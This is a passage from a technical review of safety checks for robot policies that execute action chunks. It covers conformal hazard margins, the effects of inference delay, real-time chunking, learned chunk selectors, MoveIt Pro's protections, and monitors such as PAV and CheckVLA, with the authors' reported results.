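where the remaining clearance is the predicted distance after subtracting the hazard margin. The calibration controls only ε. In the test with ε = 5%, the second event occurred in 12% of CAST's episodes, which puts the bound at roughly 17%. For an unverified chunk, the remaining clearance can be negative from the start, and then the bound says nothing useful.

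The theorem also assumes that the robot's actions don't affect how the hazard moves, because the forecast errors must not depend on which chunk CAST chooses. A person who steps aside for the arm or reaches towards it breaks this assumption. The 5% is also an average over deployments like the recorded ones, so the rate could be higher in a particular room or with a particular person.

Calibrating predictions of the robot's own motion is harder, because those errors do depend on the chosen plan. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, calibrate such predictions for simulated vehicles that park using camera images. They state that their 95% guarantee doesn't hold for all candidate plans at once. If 20 candidates each have a 5% chance of leaving their margins, on average one will, and the planner may choose that one because its error makes it look good. Their proof therefore also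 assumes that the selected plan is comparable to those in the calibration set.

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) handles the problem by calibrating on the trajectories the planner selects. It scores whole driving sessions, since moments from the same drive are not independent. The selection procedure has to stay the same after calibration, so an engineer who changes the planner has to calibrate again.

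### What happens when no chunk passes

The clearest evidence about unverified execution comes from the Square task with a moving cylinder near the path to the peg. Moroncelli ran CAST for 1,200 episodes. In 554 of them, the robot executed only chunks that had passed the check, and it never violated the constraint. In every episode with a violation, the robot had executed at least one fallback chunk that had failed the check.

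More than half of the episodes included some unverified motion, even though CAST checks every chunk the policy proposes. The fallback was usually a filter that tries to repair a rejected chunk in a limited number of attempts. The robot executes the result even if it still fails the check.

The two groups of episodes differ in more than the check, because the robot needs a fallback mainly when the cylinder is in an awkward place. Those episodes would probably have been more dangerous anyway. Zero violations in 554 episodes is also compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.5%. But the result agrees with the theorem, which covers only chunks that pass the check.

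In another experiment, Moroncelli replaced the unverified correction with a verified backup. The wheeled robot had to cross a corridor while a pedestrian walked through it. If no chunk passed the check, the robot either executed a filter's correction or continued with the braking manoeuvre that had passed along with its last accepted chunk. The table shows CAST's results with margins calibrated for entire episodes.

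| Fallback | Safe success | Episodes with contact |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's correction, even if it fails the check | 60% | 0.7% |
| Verified braking | 81% | 1.3% |

Verified braking made the robot much more successful but didn't reduce contact. Across all the controllers in the experiment, 50 episodes with verified braking ended in contact. In each, the pedestrian reached a robot that had already stopped, which passive safety allows. Correction led to slightly less contact, perhaps because it can sometimes move the robot out of the pedestrian's way.

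The backup also needs suitable margins. When Moroncelli used the separate margins for each step, 48 contacts occurred while the robot was still executing a part of the backup that had passed the check. No such contacts occurred with episode-wide margins.

### Choosing chunks by a learned score alone

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also rejects chunks before execution, but it uses a neural network to decide. The network takes as input the instruction, the camera images, the robot's state and a chunk of five actions, and it outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence is below 0.275, the policy draws another chunk, up to a limit of five.

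The training labels come from a critic that estimates how much each chunk helps or harms the task, with a penalty for chunks shortly before a failure. A "valid" chunk is therefore one that looks promising for the task, and it may still cause a collision. The method has no safety proof.

On a test set, the network accepted 2% of the invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. These rates are good for a single decision, but each new draw adds another chance of accepting an invalid chunk. If the policy proposes only invalid chunks and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of five passes is almost 10%. If all five fail, the robot still executes the one with the best predicted effect on the task. It therefore executes an invalid chunk in either case, whereas a verified backup would let it stop. Pre-VLA also leaves the first 20 steps of every episode unchecked.

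Sun and colleagues tested Pre-VLA with a VLA called RynnVLA-002 on the four LIBERO task groups, using 10,000 episodes per group.

| Task group | Success without Pre-VLA | Success with Pre-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| LIBERO-Object | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 39.5% | 45.7% |
| Average | 30.8% | 37.6% |

Choosing a chunk at random from several gave no consistent improvement, so the gain comes from how the network selects chunks. The unfiltered policy is unusually weak, which Sun and colleagues attribute to how its training data was cleaned. On six tasks that the policy already did well, Pre-VLA raised success from 86.5% to 90.7%. Sun and colleagues don't report collisions.

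Checking one chunk takes 183.9 milliseconds on average. With the extra chunks, a decision takes 1,098 milliseconds instead of 614. Five actions last only a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual rate, but the simulation pauses while the robot computes.

A learned score can be much faster. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train a small network on whether earlier episodes succeeded and use it to choose between two chunks from π0.5. In simulation, this added 5.4% to the time per decision. On a real Franka arm, average success over three tasks rose from 44.7% to 67.3%, with 50 trials per task and method. The network scores only the eight actions the robot will execute, while the similar method in *DiVeR* (2026) scores the whole chunk.

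These real-robot results support the part of CAST that ranks chunks for task success. They don't test its safety check, because Hsieh and colleagues' network learns only from success and failure and always executes one of the two chunks.

Training a network to predict clearance instead of success doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues tested a planner that penalises plans for which such a network predicts a collision. In a simulated tractor-trailer parking task, 41.7% of its episodes were unsafe. Like the slack in Cui and colleagues' filter, a penalty still allows violations, and it has no effect when the network fails to predict the collision. The full method of Kim, Yuceel and colleagues predicts the vehicle's motion, adds calibrated margins and checks the result against the geometry of the scene, with a verified stop as backup. It had no unsafe episodes in 96 attempts.

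## What does computing delay do to a safety check?

A verified prefix lasts for a fixed number of control steps, but the time a policy needs to compute its next chunk varies. If the chunk arrives late, the robot may go on to execute unverified actions. Even when the chunk arrives on time, the delay changes which actions the robot executes and how old the information behind them is.

### Waiting or moving during inference

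Inference is the computation that turns an observation into a chunk. With *synchronous inference*, the robot finishes its current actions, takes a new observation and waits for the next chunk. With *asynchronous inference*, the policy computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one.

*Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025), a post by π0.5's developer, Physical Intelligence, lists typical delays for robots that run the model on a separate computer. The total is 108 milliseconds for a stationary robot and 139 for a mobile one. The model takes 97 milliseconds, and the network, image resizing and other overheads take the rest. At 50 commands per second, a chunk arrives five to seven control steps after the camera image used to compute it.

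Physical Intelligence first ran π0.5 synchronously, so the arm began every chunk from rest. This makes a safety check easier, because the check can cover the h actions and the stop after them, and the arm then stands still until the next chunk arrives, however long that takes. But objects keep moving while the robot waits. On a conveyor-belt task with h = 10, Li and colleagues measured 20% success with synchronous policies and 60–75% with asynchronous ones.

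### How old is the information behind each action?

Suppose the delay is 100 milliseconds and a control step lasts 20, so d = 5 steps. While the policy computes, the robot executes five more actions from the old chunk. The first five actions of the new chunk were meant for that period, so the robot discards them when the chunk arrives. It starts with action 6, when the picture the policy used is 100 milliseconds old, and the picture ages another 20 milliseconds with each action. If the robot executes 25 actions per chunk, it ends with action 30, when the picture is 580 milliseconds old.

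To keep an asynchronous robot supplied with actions, the execution horizon has to satisfy

$$d \le h \le H-d .$$

*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) explains both limits. The policy computes one chunk at a time, so a new chunk can arrive at most once every d steps, and a robot that executes fewer than d actions per chunk would have to wait for the next one. Each chunk has only H − d usable actions left when it arrives, and these must last until the next handover. With H = 50 and d = 5, h can range from 5 to 45. With d = 16, the range shrinks to 16 to 34, and once d exceeds half of H, no value of h works. Keeping h within these limits ensures that the robot always has an action to execute, but not that the action has passed a check.

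The usual value of d also understates the age of the information. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* leaves camera delay out of its definition for simplicity, while *F2F-AP* (2026) adds delays outside inference to the total. A check that protects people needs the full age. Thumm and colleagues assume a hand speed of 1.6 m/s, at which another 50 milliseconds of camera delay adds 8 centimetres to the distance the hand may have moved.

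Actions computed from an old observation can still be checked against a new one. PACS, for example, keeps checking while the policy computes its next chunk, so it can brake immediately if a person steps in.

Without such a filter, the robot can react only through its policy. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) calculate the longest reaction time, which occurs when something changes just after the camera takes a picture. Let L be the inference time and D the time the robot spends executing actions from each chunk. A synchronous robot finishes the current inference, executes the resulting actions and then runs inference again, which takes D + 2L. An asynchronous robot that starts a new inference as soon as the last one ends takes only 2L. For π0.5 on one graphics card, with L = 29.4 milliseconds and D = 500 milliseconds, the reaction time is 559 milliseconds for the synchronous robot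 and 59 milliseconds for the asynchronous one.

Much of that difference comes from the execution horizon, because the synchronous robot in this comparison commits to 25 actions at a time. With five actions per chunk, it would need 159 milliseconds. Constant inference also has a drawback, because it makes the robot switch chunks more often. *React When You Need To* (2026) describes a compromise in which the robot runs inference less often by default and more often when it detects a significant change in the scene.

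### Which actions the check has to cover

With computing delay, checking the first h actions of a chunk is not enough. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives an example with a chunk of 12 actions, an execution horizon of 8 and a delay of 4 steps. The robot discards actions 1 to 4 and executes actions 5 to 12. A check on the first eight actions would miss actions 9 to 12 and include the four that the robot discards.

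The check therefore has to reach action d + h. It also has to start from where the robot will be after the d remaining actions of the old chunk. If five actions remain and each moves the gripper 1 centimetre, a check that starts from the position in the picture is 5 centimetres off. RAIL avoids both problems because its new chunks already begin at the handover.

### When the next chunk is late

Suppose a robot is executing its first chunk, and the safety check has covered the first 25 actions, each lasting 20 milliseconds. After action 20, the policy starts computing the next chunk. This should take 5 steps, so the new chunk can take over after action 25. But the network is slow and takes 15 steps. If the robot keeps following the old chunk, it executes actions 26 to 35 unchecked. These ten actions last 0.2 seconds, during which an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 10 centimetres.

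In general, if inference starts after g actions and takes at most d_max steps, the robot may execute g + d_max actions before the new chunk takes over. All of them have passed a check only if

$$v \ge g+d_{\max} .$$

In the example, the system would have to verify 35 actions, or start inference after action 10 instead of action 20. The delay has to include the time for checking the new chunk, because the robot can't safely switch to it until the check finishes. A check that takes 0.42 seconds, like RAIL's, would add 21 steps. With 5 steps of inference, the total delay would be 26 steps, so 25 verified actions would be too few even if inference started before action 1.

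The alternative is a verified backup manoeuvre that starts no later than the end of action v. In the example, the robot begins to brake after action 25 unless a checked chunk is ready. Braking at 5 m/s², it stops within 2.5 centimetres. This works for any delay, but the brake command has to come from something that keeps running when the policy's computer hangs.

A stop turns the unchecked motion into waiting time. *SR-VLA* (2026) defines the stall between chunks as

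$$T_{\text{stall}}=\max(0,\;T_{\text{inf}}-T_{\text{hidden}}),$$

where T_inf is the time needed to prepare the next chunk and T_hidden is the part of it during which the robot still has actions to execute. In the example, these are 0.3 and 0.1 seconds, so the robot waits for 0.2 seconds, plus the time lost in braking and speeding up again.

Verifying more actions avoids this wait but requires more clearance around people. Another ten actions extend the checked period by 0.2 seconds, in which a hand moving at 1.6 m/s can travel 32 centimetres. The robot would have to keep that much extra space clear at all times to allow for an occasional late chunk. A sensible design starts inference early enough to cover the usual delay and relies on the backup for longer delays.

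Nobody can be sure of the longest delay on an ordinary network, so systems estimate it. Real-time chunking, a method described below, uses the longest of its recent delays. In the example, if those delays were all 5 steps, its estimate would be 5 steps. *World Action Models in Real Time* (Cai, Liu and Rong, 2026) uses the median of the measured delays, so up to half of the chunks may arrive later than estimated.

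A wrong delay estimate can also make the robot jump at the handover between chunks. Suppose a controller always starts the new chunk at the action meant for a delay of 8 steps, but computing the chunk takes 10. The robot then receives a target from two steps ago, and if it moves 1 centimetre per step, it jerks back by 2 centimetres. Cai, Liu and Rong point out that later blending cannot repair such a jump. *Pixel* (2026) discards any additional steps that the robot has executed in the meantime. In *SmoothRL* (2026), a chunk that is ready early waits for a fixed handover time, so a checker can use the exact point where the new chunk will begin. Neither method verifies the extra actions the robot executes when a chunk is late.

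### Real-time chunking

*Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists three problems with simply switching to each new chunk when it arrives: jumps between chunks, outdated pictures and open-loop execution.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine) introduces real-time chunking (RTC), which makes successive chunks fit together. It works with policies that refine a chunk over several rounds. The robot will execute the next d actions of the old chunk while the policy computes the new one, so RTC fixes those actions as the start of the new chunk. The policy then fills in the rest to match, much like filling in a missing part of a photograph.

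In each round, the program pulls action i of the unfinished chunk towards the old chunk's action for the same moment. The strength of the pull, with i counted from zero, is

$$W_i=\begin{cases}1 & i<d\\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d\le i<H-h\\[2pt] 0 & i\ge H-h\end{cases}\qquad c_i=\frac{H-h-i}{H-h-d+1}.$$

With H = 16, d = 4 and h = 5, the first four actions get the full weight of 1. Over the next seven, the weight falls from 0.71 to 0.01, so the policy can depart more and more from its old plan in response to the new picture. The last five actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the policy generates them freely.

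Black, Galliker and Levine tested RTC with π0.5 on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match. Task progress per unit of time didn't fall when they added 200 milliseconds of delay, whereas it fell steadily with synchronous inference. Temporal ensembling, which averages overlapping chunks, made the arms oscillate so violently at the longer delays that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

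Smooth handovers therefore improve safety somewhat by preventing sudden accelerations. But RTC has no model of obstacles, and the experiments didn't measure collisions. If a box appears in the arm's way, RTC still pulls the new chunk towards the old one, which was made for a scene without the box. Cai, Liu and Rong say the constraint does harm in this case, and none of the methods they compared can handle it.

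The pull doesn't guarantee an exact match either. On Cai, Liu and Rong's two-armed robot, with a delay of about 0.8 seconds, the new actions still differed clearly from the old ones in the part RTC should have held fixed. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) presents a later version that trains the policy to continue from a given beginning. On the same robot, this kept the differences close to zero. It also scored 96 out of 100 on a conveyor-belt task, against 30 for the original RTC and 20 for synchronous inference, though with only five trials each. With either version, a checker still has to test the actual movement from the last old action to the first new one.

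### Predicting where the robot will be

The robot can estimate its own position at handover, but it can't know what the room will look like. If the gripper is at 10 centimetres and five remaining actions each move it forward by 1 centimetre, it will be at 15 centimetres when the new chunk takes over. VLASH, by Tang and colleagues, gives the policy this future position and the current image, so the new chunk starts where the arm will be. This makes the handover smoother without extra computation during inference.

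Existing VLAs make little use of the robot's position, so Tang and colleagues fine-tune them first. They pair each picture with positions and actions from slightly later in the same demonstration. The policy must then use both the position and the picture to predict the right actions.

With a delay of four steps, VLASH succeeded in 81.7% of episodes on Kinetix, a set of fast-moving simulated tasks, compared with 51.2% for plain switching. On a real robot, it returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves, while RTC, plain switching and synchronous inference returned none.

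These results concern task success. The forecast assumes that the arm carries out its commands accurately and that the delay is as expected. In the overrun example, an arm moving 1 centimetre per step would be 10 centimetres beyond its predicted position when the chunk arrived. The forecast also doesn't make the picture any newer, so VLASH can't avoid an obstacle that appeared during inference. *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts the observation at handover, but a prediction can't show a hand that entered the scene unexpectedly after the last real picture.

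A safety check can start from the same forecast position if it adds a margin for the forecast's error. It still has to test the path from there against obstacles.

### Using a newer picture after inference has started

Other methods use images that arrive while the policy is computing or the robot is moving. Sendai and colleagues add a small network that runs at every control step. It receives the latest observation, the planned action and that action's place in the chunk, and outputs a correction to the action. In the LIBERO simulation, with h = 40 and a delay of 10 steps, the correction raised the success rate from 64.4% to 84.2%.

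Such corrections can invalidate a check that ran when the chunk arrived, because the robot no longer executes the actions that passed. If the actions are displacements and the network may alter each by 2 millimetres, the arm can be 2 centimetres off the verified path after ten steps. The check has to either allow for the largest total correction or run after the network, on the command sent to the motors.

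*PACT-VLA* (2026) keeps each chunk intact. The policy generates several candidate chunks from the old picture, then selects the one that best fits a newer picture just before the robot commits to it. With a delay of four steps, this raised average success on Kinetix by 15 percentage points over RTC. The paper calls this selection "verification", but the selection measures agreement with the policy and doesn't test for collisions. A collision check could run at the same time on the same newer picture.

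### What robots do while they wait

While a robot waits for a new chunk, it can pause, repeat its last action or reuse actions from older chunks. A pause is safe only if the robot has room to stop and can safely stay where it stops.

The effect of repeating an action depends on whether the action is a target position or a displacement. If it is a target position, the arm moves there and stays. If it is a displacement of 1 centimetre, ten repetitions move the arm 10 centimetres further than the chunk specified. A designer who adds a "repeat last action" rule to an existing system should check which kind of action the policy produces.

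Reuse usually means continuing with the tail of the old chunk, as in the overrun example. *Reflex* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead reuses the policy's chunks from previous successful episodes, mainly to save computing time. When the robot needs new actions, *Reflex* finds the 16 stored situations most similar to the current one, averages their chunks and applies a small learned correction. It returns to the policy at regular intervals and whenever progress stalls. On a real SO-101 arm, 79.3% of decisions came from stored chunks, and decisions took about a third of the usual time.

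A stored chunk isn't verified for the current scene, because the earlier episode may have succeeded despite a collision, or the table may have been empty at the time. Averaging can also combine safe paths into one that hits something, as in temporal ensembling. The stall detector reacts to a lack of progress, so an arm moving steadily towards an obstacle won't trigger it. However, the time saved could be used to check the finished chunk properly.

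### MoveIt Pro, a system in practical use

MoveIt Pro is commercial software for controlling robot arms. Its component ExecutePolicy connects a learned policy to a robot, and PickNik's *Connect a VLA Policy to the ExecutePolicy Behavior* documents how it treats each chunk. Four protections stand between the policy and the arm:

| Protection | What it does | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint limits | Rejects a chunk if a sampled point exceeds a limit on position, speed or acceleration | A brief excess of speed between samples |
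| Collision check | Rejects a chunk that would make the robot hit itself or a known object, and monitors the scene throughout the run | Objects missing from the software's map |
| Force limit | Stops the run when a force or torque reading crosses a threshold | Contact below the threshold |
| Continuity | Smooths and joins chunks, and requests the next one early | A chunk that is very late |

The collision check enlarges the robot by 1 centimetre when testing it against the surroundings, so, like the sampled checks discussed earlier, it can tolerate some movement between tested points. An object that appears during the run stops the robot, but the documentation describes no allowance for how far a person could move while the arm brakes. It also doesn't specify whether a collision in the unused tail is enough to reject a chunk. The force limit depends heavily on its settings, and PickNik's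 own cube-stacking example sets the force threshold to more than five times the default.

The user chooses a *committed window*, the number of actions w that the robot executes from each chunk. With control steps of length Δt and a round trip of L seconds from request to response, PickNik gives two rules:

$$(w-1)\,\Delta t \ge 2L,\qquad w+\frac{L}{\Delta t}\le H .$$

The right-hand rule is the upper limit on the execution horizon given earlier. The left-hand rule is stricter than h ≥ d and leaves a reserve for slow responses. Both can hold only if L is at most (H − 1)Δt/3, which is about 1.6 seconds for the cube-stacking example with 50 actions of 0.1 seconds. The example's window of 20 actions covers round trips of up to 0.95 seconds. At that limit, the robot discards about ten actions and executes the next 20, so the last one is based on an image almost three seconds old.

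None of the four protections applies to a simple gripper that takes a single opening command. The software only keeps that command within the gripper's mechanical range, so the policy can open the gripper while it is holding something. A multi-jointed hand can have all four protections if it runs on the same type of controller as the arm.

ExecutePolicy reads its contact rules only when the run starts. If the task involves grasping a cup, the user has to permit contact with the cup beforehand, or the software will reject every chunk from the moment the gripper touches it. The permission then lasts for the whole run, even when contact would be an accident. The software also doesn't update which objects are attached to the robot, so after the gripper picks up a long box, the check doesn't treat the box as part of the arm.

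When a chunk is late, the arm comes to rest at the end of the committed window instead of continuing with old actions. This follows the rule that a stop must be ready when the checked actions run out, though PickNik doesn't claim to have proved the system safe. If the policy doesn't respond within a time limit (three seconds by default, ten in the example), the run fails. During a pause, the arm maintains any contact it was already making, as long as the force stays below the threshold.

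If the chunk arrives in time, the arm restarts without warning and goes straight into the next action, limited only by what its joints allow. The image that action is based on may be several seconds old. PickNik therefore warns users never to treat a pause as a safe moment to approach. Someone who reaches in to free a jammed object may be in the arm's path when it restarts, and the collision check can protect them only if the software's map includes them.

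## Can learned signals decide how many actions to execute?

Computing delay limits the execution horizon to a range, but many systems use one fixed value from that range for every chunk. Several recent methods use a learned signal instead. Some apply it before the robot moves, to decide how many actions of a new chunk to commit to. Others monitor the robot while it moves and decide whether to continue with the chunk or replace the rest. Researchers often call both "verification", but the signals mostly measure whether the policy's predictions are consistent with each other or whether it is likely to complete the task, not whether the arm will hit something.

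### Accepting the actions that the policy repeats

Many methods take their signal from the policy itself. AutoHorizon, the method in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, uses the attention weights between the actions of a chunk to estimate how far ahead the policy can predict reliably. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note in *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) that adaptive action chunking (AAC) sets the horizon from the entropy of the predicted actions, a measure of how widely they spread. PACE and *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction* (DEHP) also choose the horizon separately for each chunk.

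In *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the policy regenerate parts of its chunk and measure how much they change. Their method, A³ (Adaptive Action Acceptance), works as follows:

1. The policy draws eight chunks from the same observation. A program adds up the movements in each chunk to get the path the gripper would follow, and groups similar paths together.
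2. The program chooses a group that is both large and tightly packed and takes its most central chunk as a draft. Each action in the draft gets a consensus score, which is high if the other paths in the group run close by at that step.
3. For each action, the program fixes all the actions with higher scores and has the policy generate this action again. The action passes if its new value is close enough to the old one.
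4. The program repeats the test with all the *earlier* actions fixed instead.
5. The robot executes the longest prefix in which every action passes both tests.

The two tests can give different results, for example when the eight chunks agree on where the gripper should be at action 9 but not on how to get there. Step 3 fixes action 9 and tests whether action 5 still fits a path that ends there, while Step 4 tests whether action 5 follows naturally from actions 1 to 4.

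Each component of a regenerated action is "close enough" to the draft if the two differ by no more than one standard deviation of that component in the policy's training data. If the demonstrations mostly contain movements between −2 and 2 centimetres per step, a regenerated movement can differ from the draft by about 1 centimetre and still pass. Ten differences of that size in the same direction would add up to 10 centimetres. The tests also don't check the command that opens or closes the gripper.

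On LIBERO, π0.5 with A³ succeeded in about 98% of episodes and executed an average of 9.7 actions from each 10-action chunk. Always executing all 10 actions gave a success rate of 97.6%, and the two results couldn't differ much because A³ accepted nearly every chunk in full. With 20-action chunks, A³ executed 15.9 actions on average and succeeded in only 78% of episodes, compared with 75% for executing all 20. A policy that predicts 20 actions may be weaker to begin with, but A³'s tests probably also accepted many actions that the robot should have discarded.

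A³ had a clearer advantage on a real arm with 20-action chunks. It averaged 84.6% success over four tasks, compared with 79.2% for the best fixed horizon (15 actions) and 27.5% for the shortest (5 actions). Almost all of the gain over the 15-action horizon came from hanging a mug on a hook, where A³ succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts and the fixed horizon in 7. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance.

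### Estimating whether the policy can still finish

A policy can repeat a prediction reliably and still miss the object it is reaching for. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces PAV, a method that estimates the probability that the policy can still complete the task after the robot has executed a given prefix.

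PAV divides a chunk into blocks, for example ten blocks of five actions. One network predicts how the policy's internal summary of the images and the instruction will have changed after each block. Another network turns each predicted summary into a score q between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the task is still achievable after this block if it was achievable before. For a prefix of k blocks, PAV combines the scores into

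$$\tilde S_k=(q_1q_2\cdots q_k)^{1/\sqrt{k}}$$

and extends the prefix until this value first drops below a threshold, usually 0.9.

The exponent makes PAV accept longer prefixes. If every block has q = 0.95, the plain product stays above 0.9 for only two blocks, so the robot would execute 10 actions. With the exponent, it executes four blocks, or 20 actions, though the plain product for four blocks is 0.81. Kim, Lee and colleagues state that the combined score isn't a calibrated probability, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of success. PAV always executes the first block, however low its score.

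The networks learn from recorded episodes, each labelled only as a success or a failure. After a success, training raises the scores of all the executed blocks. The label doesn't identify which block caused a failure, so after a failure training lowers the product of the scores. A product of 0.35 could come from ten blocks at 0.9 each or from one block at 0.35 and nine at 1. Training also includes a small penalty on the sum of the reductions, which is 1.0 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, so it tends to lower a few scores by a lot rather than many by a little.

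In simulation, scoring a chunk takes at most 2.5 milliseconds, about 1% of the time the policy takes to generate it. Predicting the consequences of the actions seems to help. On LIBERO with 50-action chunks, PAV succeeded in 94.7% of episodes, while a version that scored the actions without predicting their consequences succeeded in 84.6%. AutoHorizon, which doesn't need recorded failures to learn from, succeeded in 94.5%.

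The LIBERO result depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.89 reduced success by nine percentage points to 85.7%, below the 87.5% from always executing 10 actions. Raising it to 0.91 gave 89.5%. The drop at 0.89 is hard to explain because the average number of actions executed hardly changed. Anyone using PAV on a new robot would have to tune the threshold carefully.

### Shorter execution is not always better

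Kim, Lee and colleagues also tested π0.5 with 32-action chunks on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-arm tasks. They reported results separately for 16 tasks that an earlier method had used. Each task had 50 episodes.

| Actions executed per chunk | Success, 16 tasks | Policy calls per episode, 16 tasks | Success, all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.4% | 181.3 | 27.4% |
| 8 | 46.8% | 75.0 | 55.8% |
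| 20 | 47.9% | 28.2 | 55.2% |
| 32 | 35.4% | 19.7 | 43.6% |
| Chosen by PAV | 54.1% | 59.8 | 58.6% |

The robot that executed only four actions at a time always had the most recent images, yet it did far worse than the others. It failed all 50 attempts at stacking three blocks, while executing eight actions at a time gave 40% success on the same task. The experiment doesn't establish why, but one possible cause is the slow start that Li and colleagues saw on the conveyor belt.

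Shortening the execution horizon to reduce unchecked motion may therefore leave the robot unable to do its task. It's often better to keep the horizon unchanged and run the safety check more often, as PACS does while the robot executes a chunk.

PAV beat the best single fixed horizon by 6.3 percentage points on the 16 tasks and by 2.9 on all 50. But the best fixed horizon varies by task. It was 20 actions for opening a laptop, with 84% success against PAV's 70%, and 32 for opening a microwave, with 58% against 42%. If an engineer picked the best of the four fixed horizons for each of the 16 tasks, average success would be 54.4%, the same as PAV's within the margin of error. That figure is slightly inflated because the horizons are picked after seeing the results. On these tasks, PAV's main benefit seems to be that engineers don't have to tune the horizon for each task.

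On a real Franka Panda arm, PAV succeeded in 74.4% of trials across three tasks with 30 trials each, compared with 41.1% for the best single fixed horizon and 54.4% when the best fixed horizon was chosen separately for each task. PAV executed 30 actions per chunk on average, but always executing 30 succeeded in only 40.0% of trials, so the gain must come from using long prefixes at some moments and short ones at others.

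At 15 actions per second, 30 actions last two seconds. In that time, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s, the speed that Thumm and colleagues assume, covers 3.2 metres. The execution horizon that works best for the task can be far too long for a robot that shares its workspace with people, unless a separate system detects them.

### Monitoring a chunk while it runs

Methods that choose a prefix in advance can't respond to an object that slips out of the gripper halfway through. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, present a monitor for such cases. It relies on a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next if the robot carries out certain actions. CheckVLA works in five steps:

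1. The policy, a modified π0.5, predicts a chunk of 50 actions. At ten actions per second, the chunk lasts five seconds.
2. Every 100 milliseconds, a separate network converts the newest images into a list of numbers called features. From these features and the next planned actions, the world model predicts the features of up to eight future time steps.
3. When the next images arrive, a program compares their features with the prediction. It scales the difference by the usual prediction error in successful episodes.
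4. A small network combines the last 32 differences into a risk score between 0 and 1. It uses many steps because contact, a blocked view or sensor noise can cause a brief mismatch when nothing is wrong.
5. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the policy computes a replacement for the rest of the chunk from the latest images.

The replacement chunk takes about 0.3 seconds to compute, and the robot keeps executing the old actions in the meantime. An arm moving at half a metre per second therefore travels another 15 centimetres after the alarm. CheckVLA keeps these old actions unchanged as the start of the new chunk, much as real-time chunking does, so that the new actions continue from the old ones.

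The new actions also stay closer to the old plan when the risk only just exceeded the threshold. The old plan's starting weight is exp(−1.38e), where e is the excess in standard deviations, and the weight then fades along the chunk. The starting weight is 78% at e = 0.18 and about 9% at e = 1.74, where the policy plans almost from scratch.

Liu and colleagues tested CheckVLA on 50 household tasks in a simulated kitchen. It succeeded in 36.1% of episodes, compared with 27.6% for a version that called the policy just as often but at regular intervals. Calling the policy at better moments accounted for 3.9 percentage points of the difference, or about half. The rest came from varying how closely the robot kept to its old plan and from a memory of earlier images, which helps the policy keep track of what it has already done.

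The CheckVLA researchers also disturbed the robot on purpose by pushing it or an object, briefly shifting its joints, or moving something it needed. In 1,080 such episodes, the robot succeeded 47.6% of the time with CheckVLA and 28.6% of the time when it executed each chunk without a monitor. The benefit depends on computing the replacement actions quickly. When this took a full second, success dropped to 31.4%, below the 34.0% the robot achieved by ignoring the alarm and waiting for the next regular chunk.

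In the tables, a *harmed* episode is one that failed with the new actions but would have succeeded without them. The term does not refer to injury or damage. Under the main test's conditions, a single replacement harmed 2.8% of the episodes that would have succeeded without it and rescued 16.9% of those that would have failed.

### What the calibrated threshold guarantees

Liu and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, which CAST also uses for its hazard margins. They record 400 successful episodes and find the highest risk in each, measured relative to the normal risk at that time step. They use the 381st smallest of these values to set the threshold. A new successful episode from the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of triggering any false alarm.

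This guarantee says nothing about missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it perfectly. Liu and colleagues calibrated several monitors in the same way and then tested how often each one detected a disturbance early enough for the robot to recover:

| Monitor | False alarms in successful episodes | Disturbances detected in time |
|---|---|---|
| CheckVLA | 4.8% | 77.9% |
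| Network that reads the policy's internal features | 5.1% | 68.6% |
| Disagreement between sampled chunks | 4.9% | 64.8% |
| World model that ignores the actions | 5.3% | 48.6% |
| World model trained on mismatched actions | 5.1% | 37.9% |

All five have nearly the same false-alarm rate, but the best detects twice as many disturbances as the worst. The comparison also shows that the world model needs the planned actions as input. Without them, it can't distinguish motion caused by the robot lifting a cup from motion caused by the cup slipping.

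Suppose a robot runs 1,000 episodes and something goes wrong in 100 of them. At CheckVLA's rates, the monitor would detect 78 of the 100 problems in time and raise about 43 false alarms in the other 900 episodes. The calibration limits false alarms but not the 22 problems that the monitor misses or detects too late. Lowering the threshold would catch some of those 22 but cause more false alarms.

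Harmless changes, such as slight camera shake and brief obstructions, increased the false-alarm rate to 6.5% on average. Liu and colleagues say that the method is not a general safety guarantee and doesn't cover missed failures, later alarms in the same episode or safety after a repair.

Calibrating on episodes in which the robot completed its task can also make the monitor worse at detecting collisions. If the definition of success ignores collisions, the calibration set can include an episode in which the arm scrapes along a shelf and then finishes the job. The calibration would then raise the threshold to avoid alarms in similar episodes. A designer who wants to detect collisions would have to remove such episodes from the calibration set and test the monitor on dangerous ones.

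### Comparing or switching actions at every step

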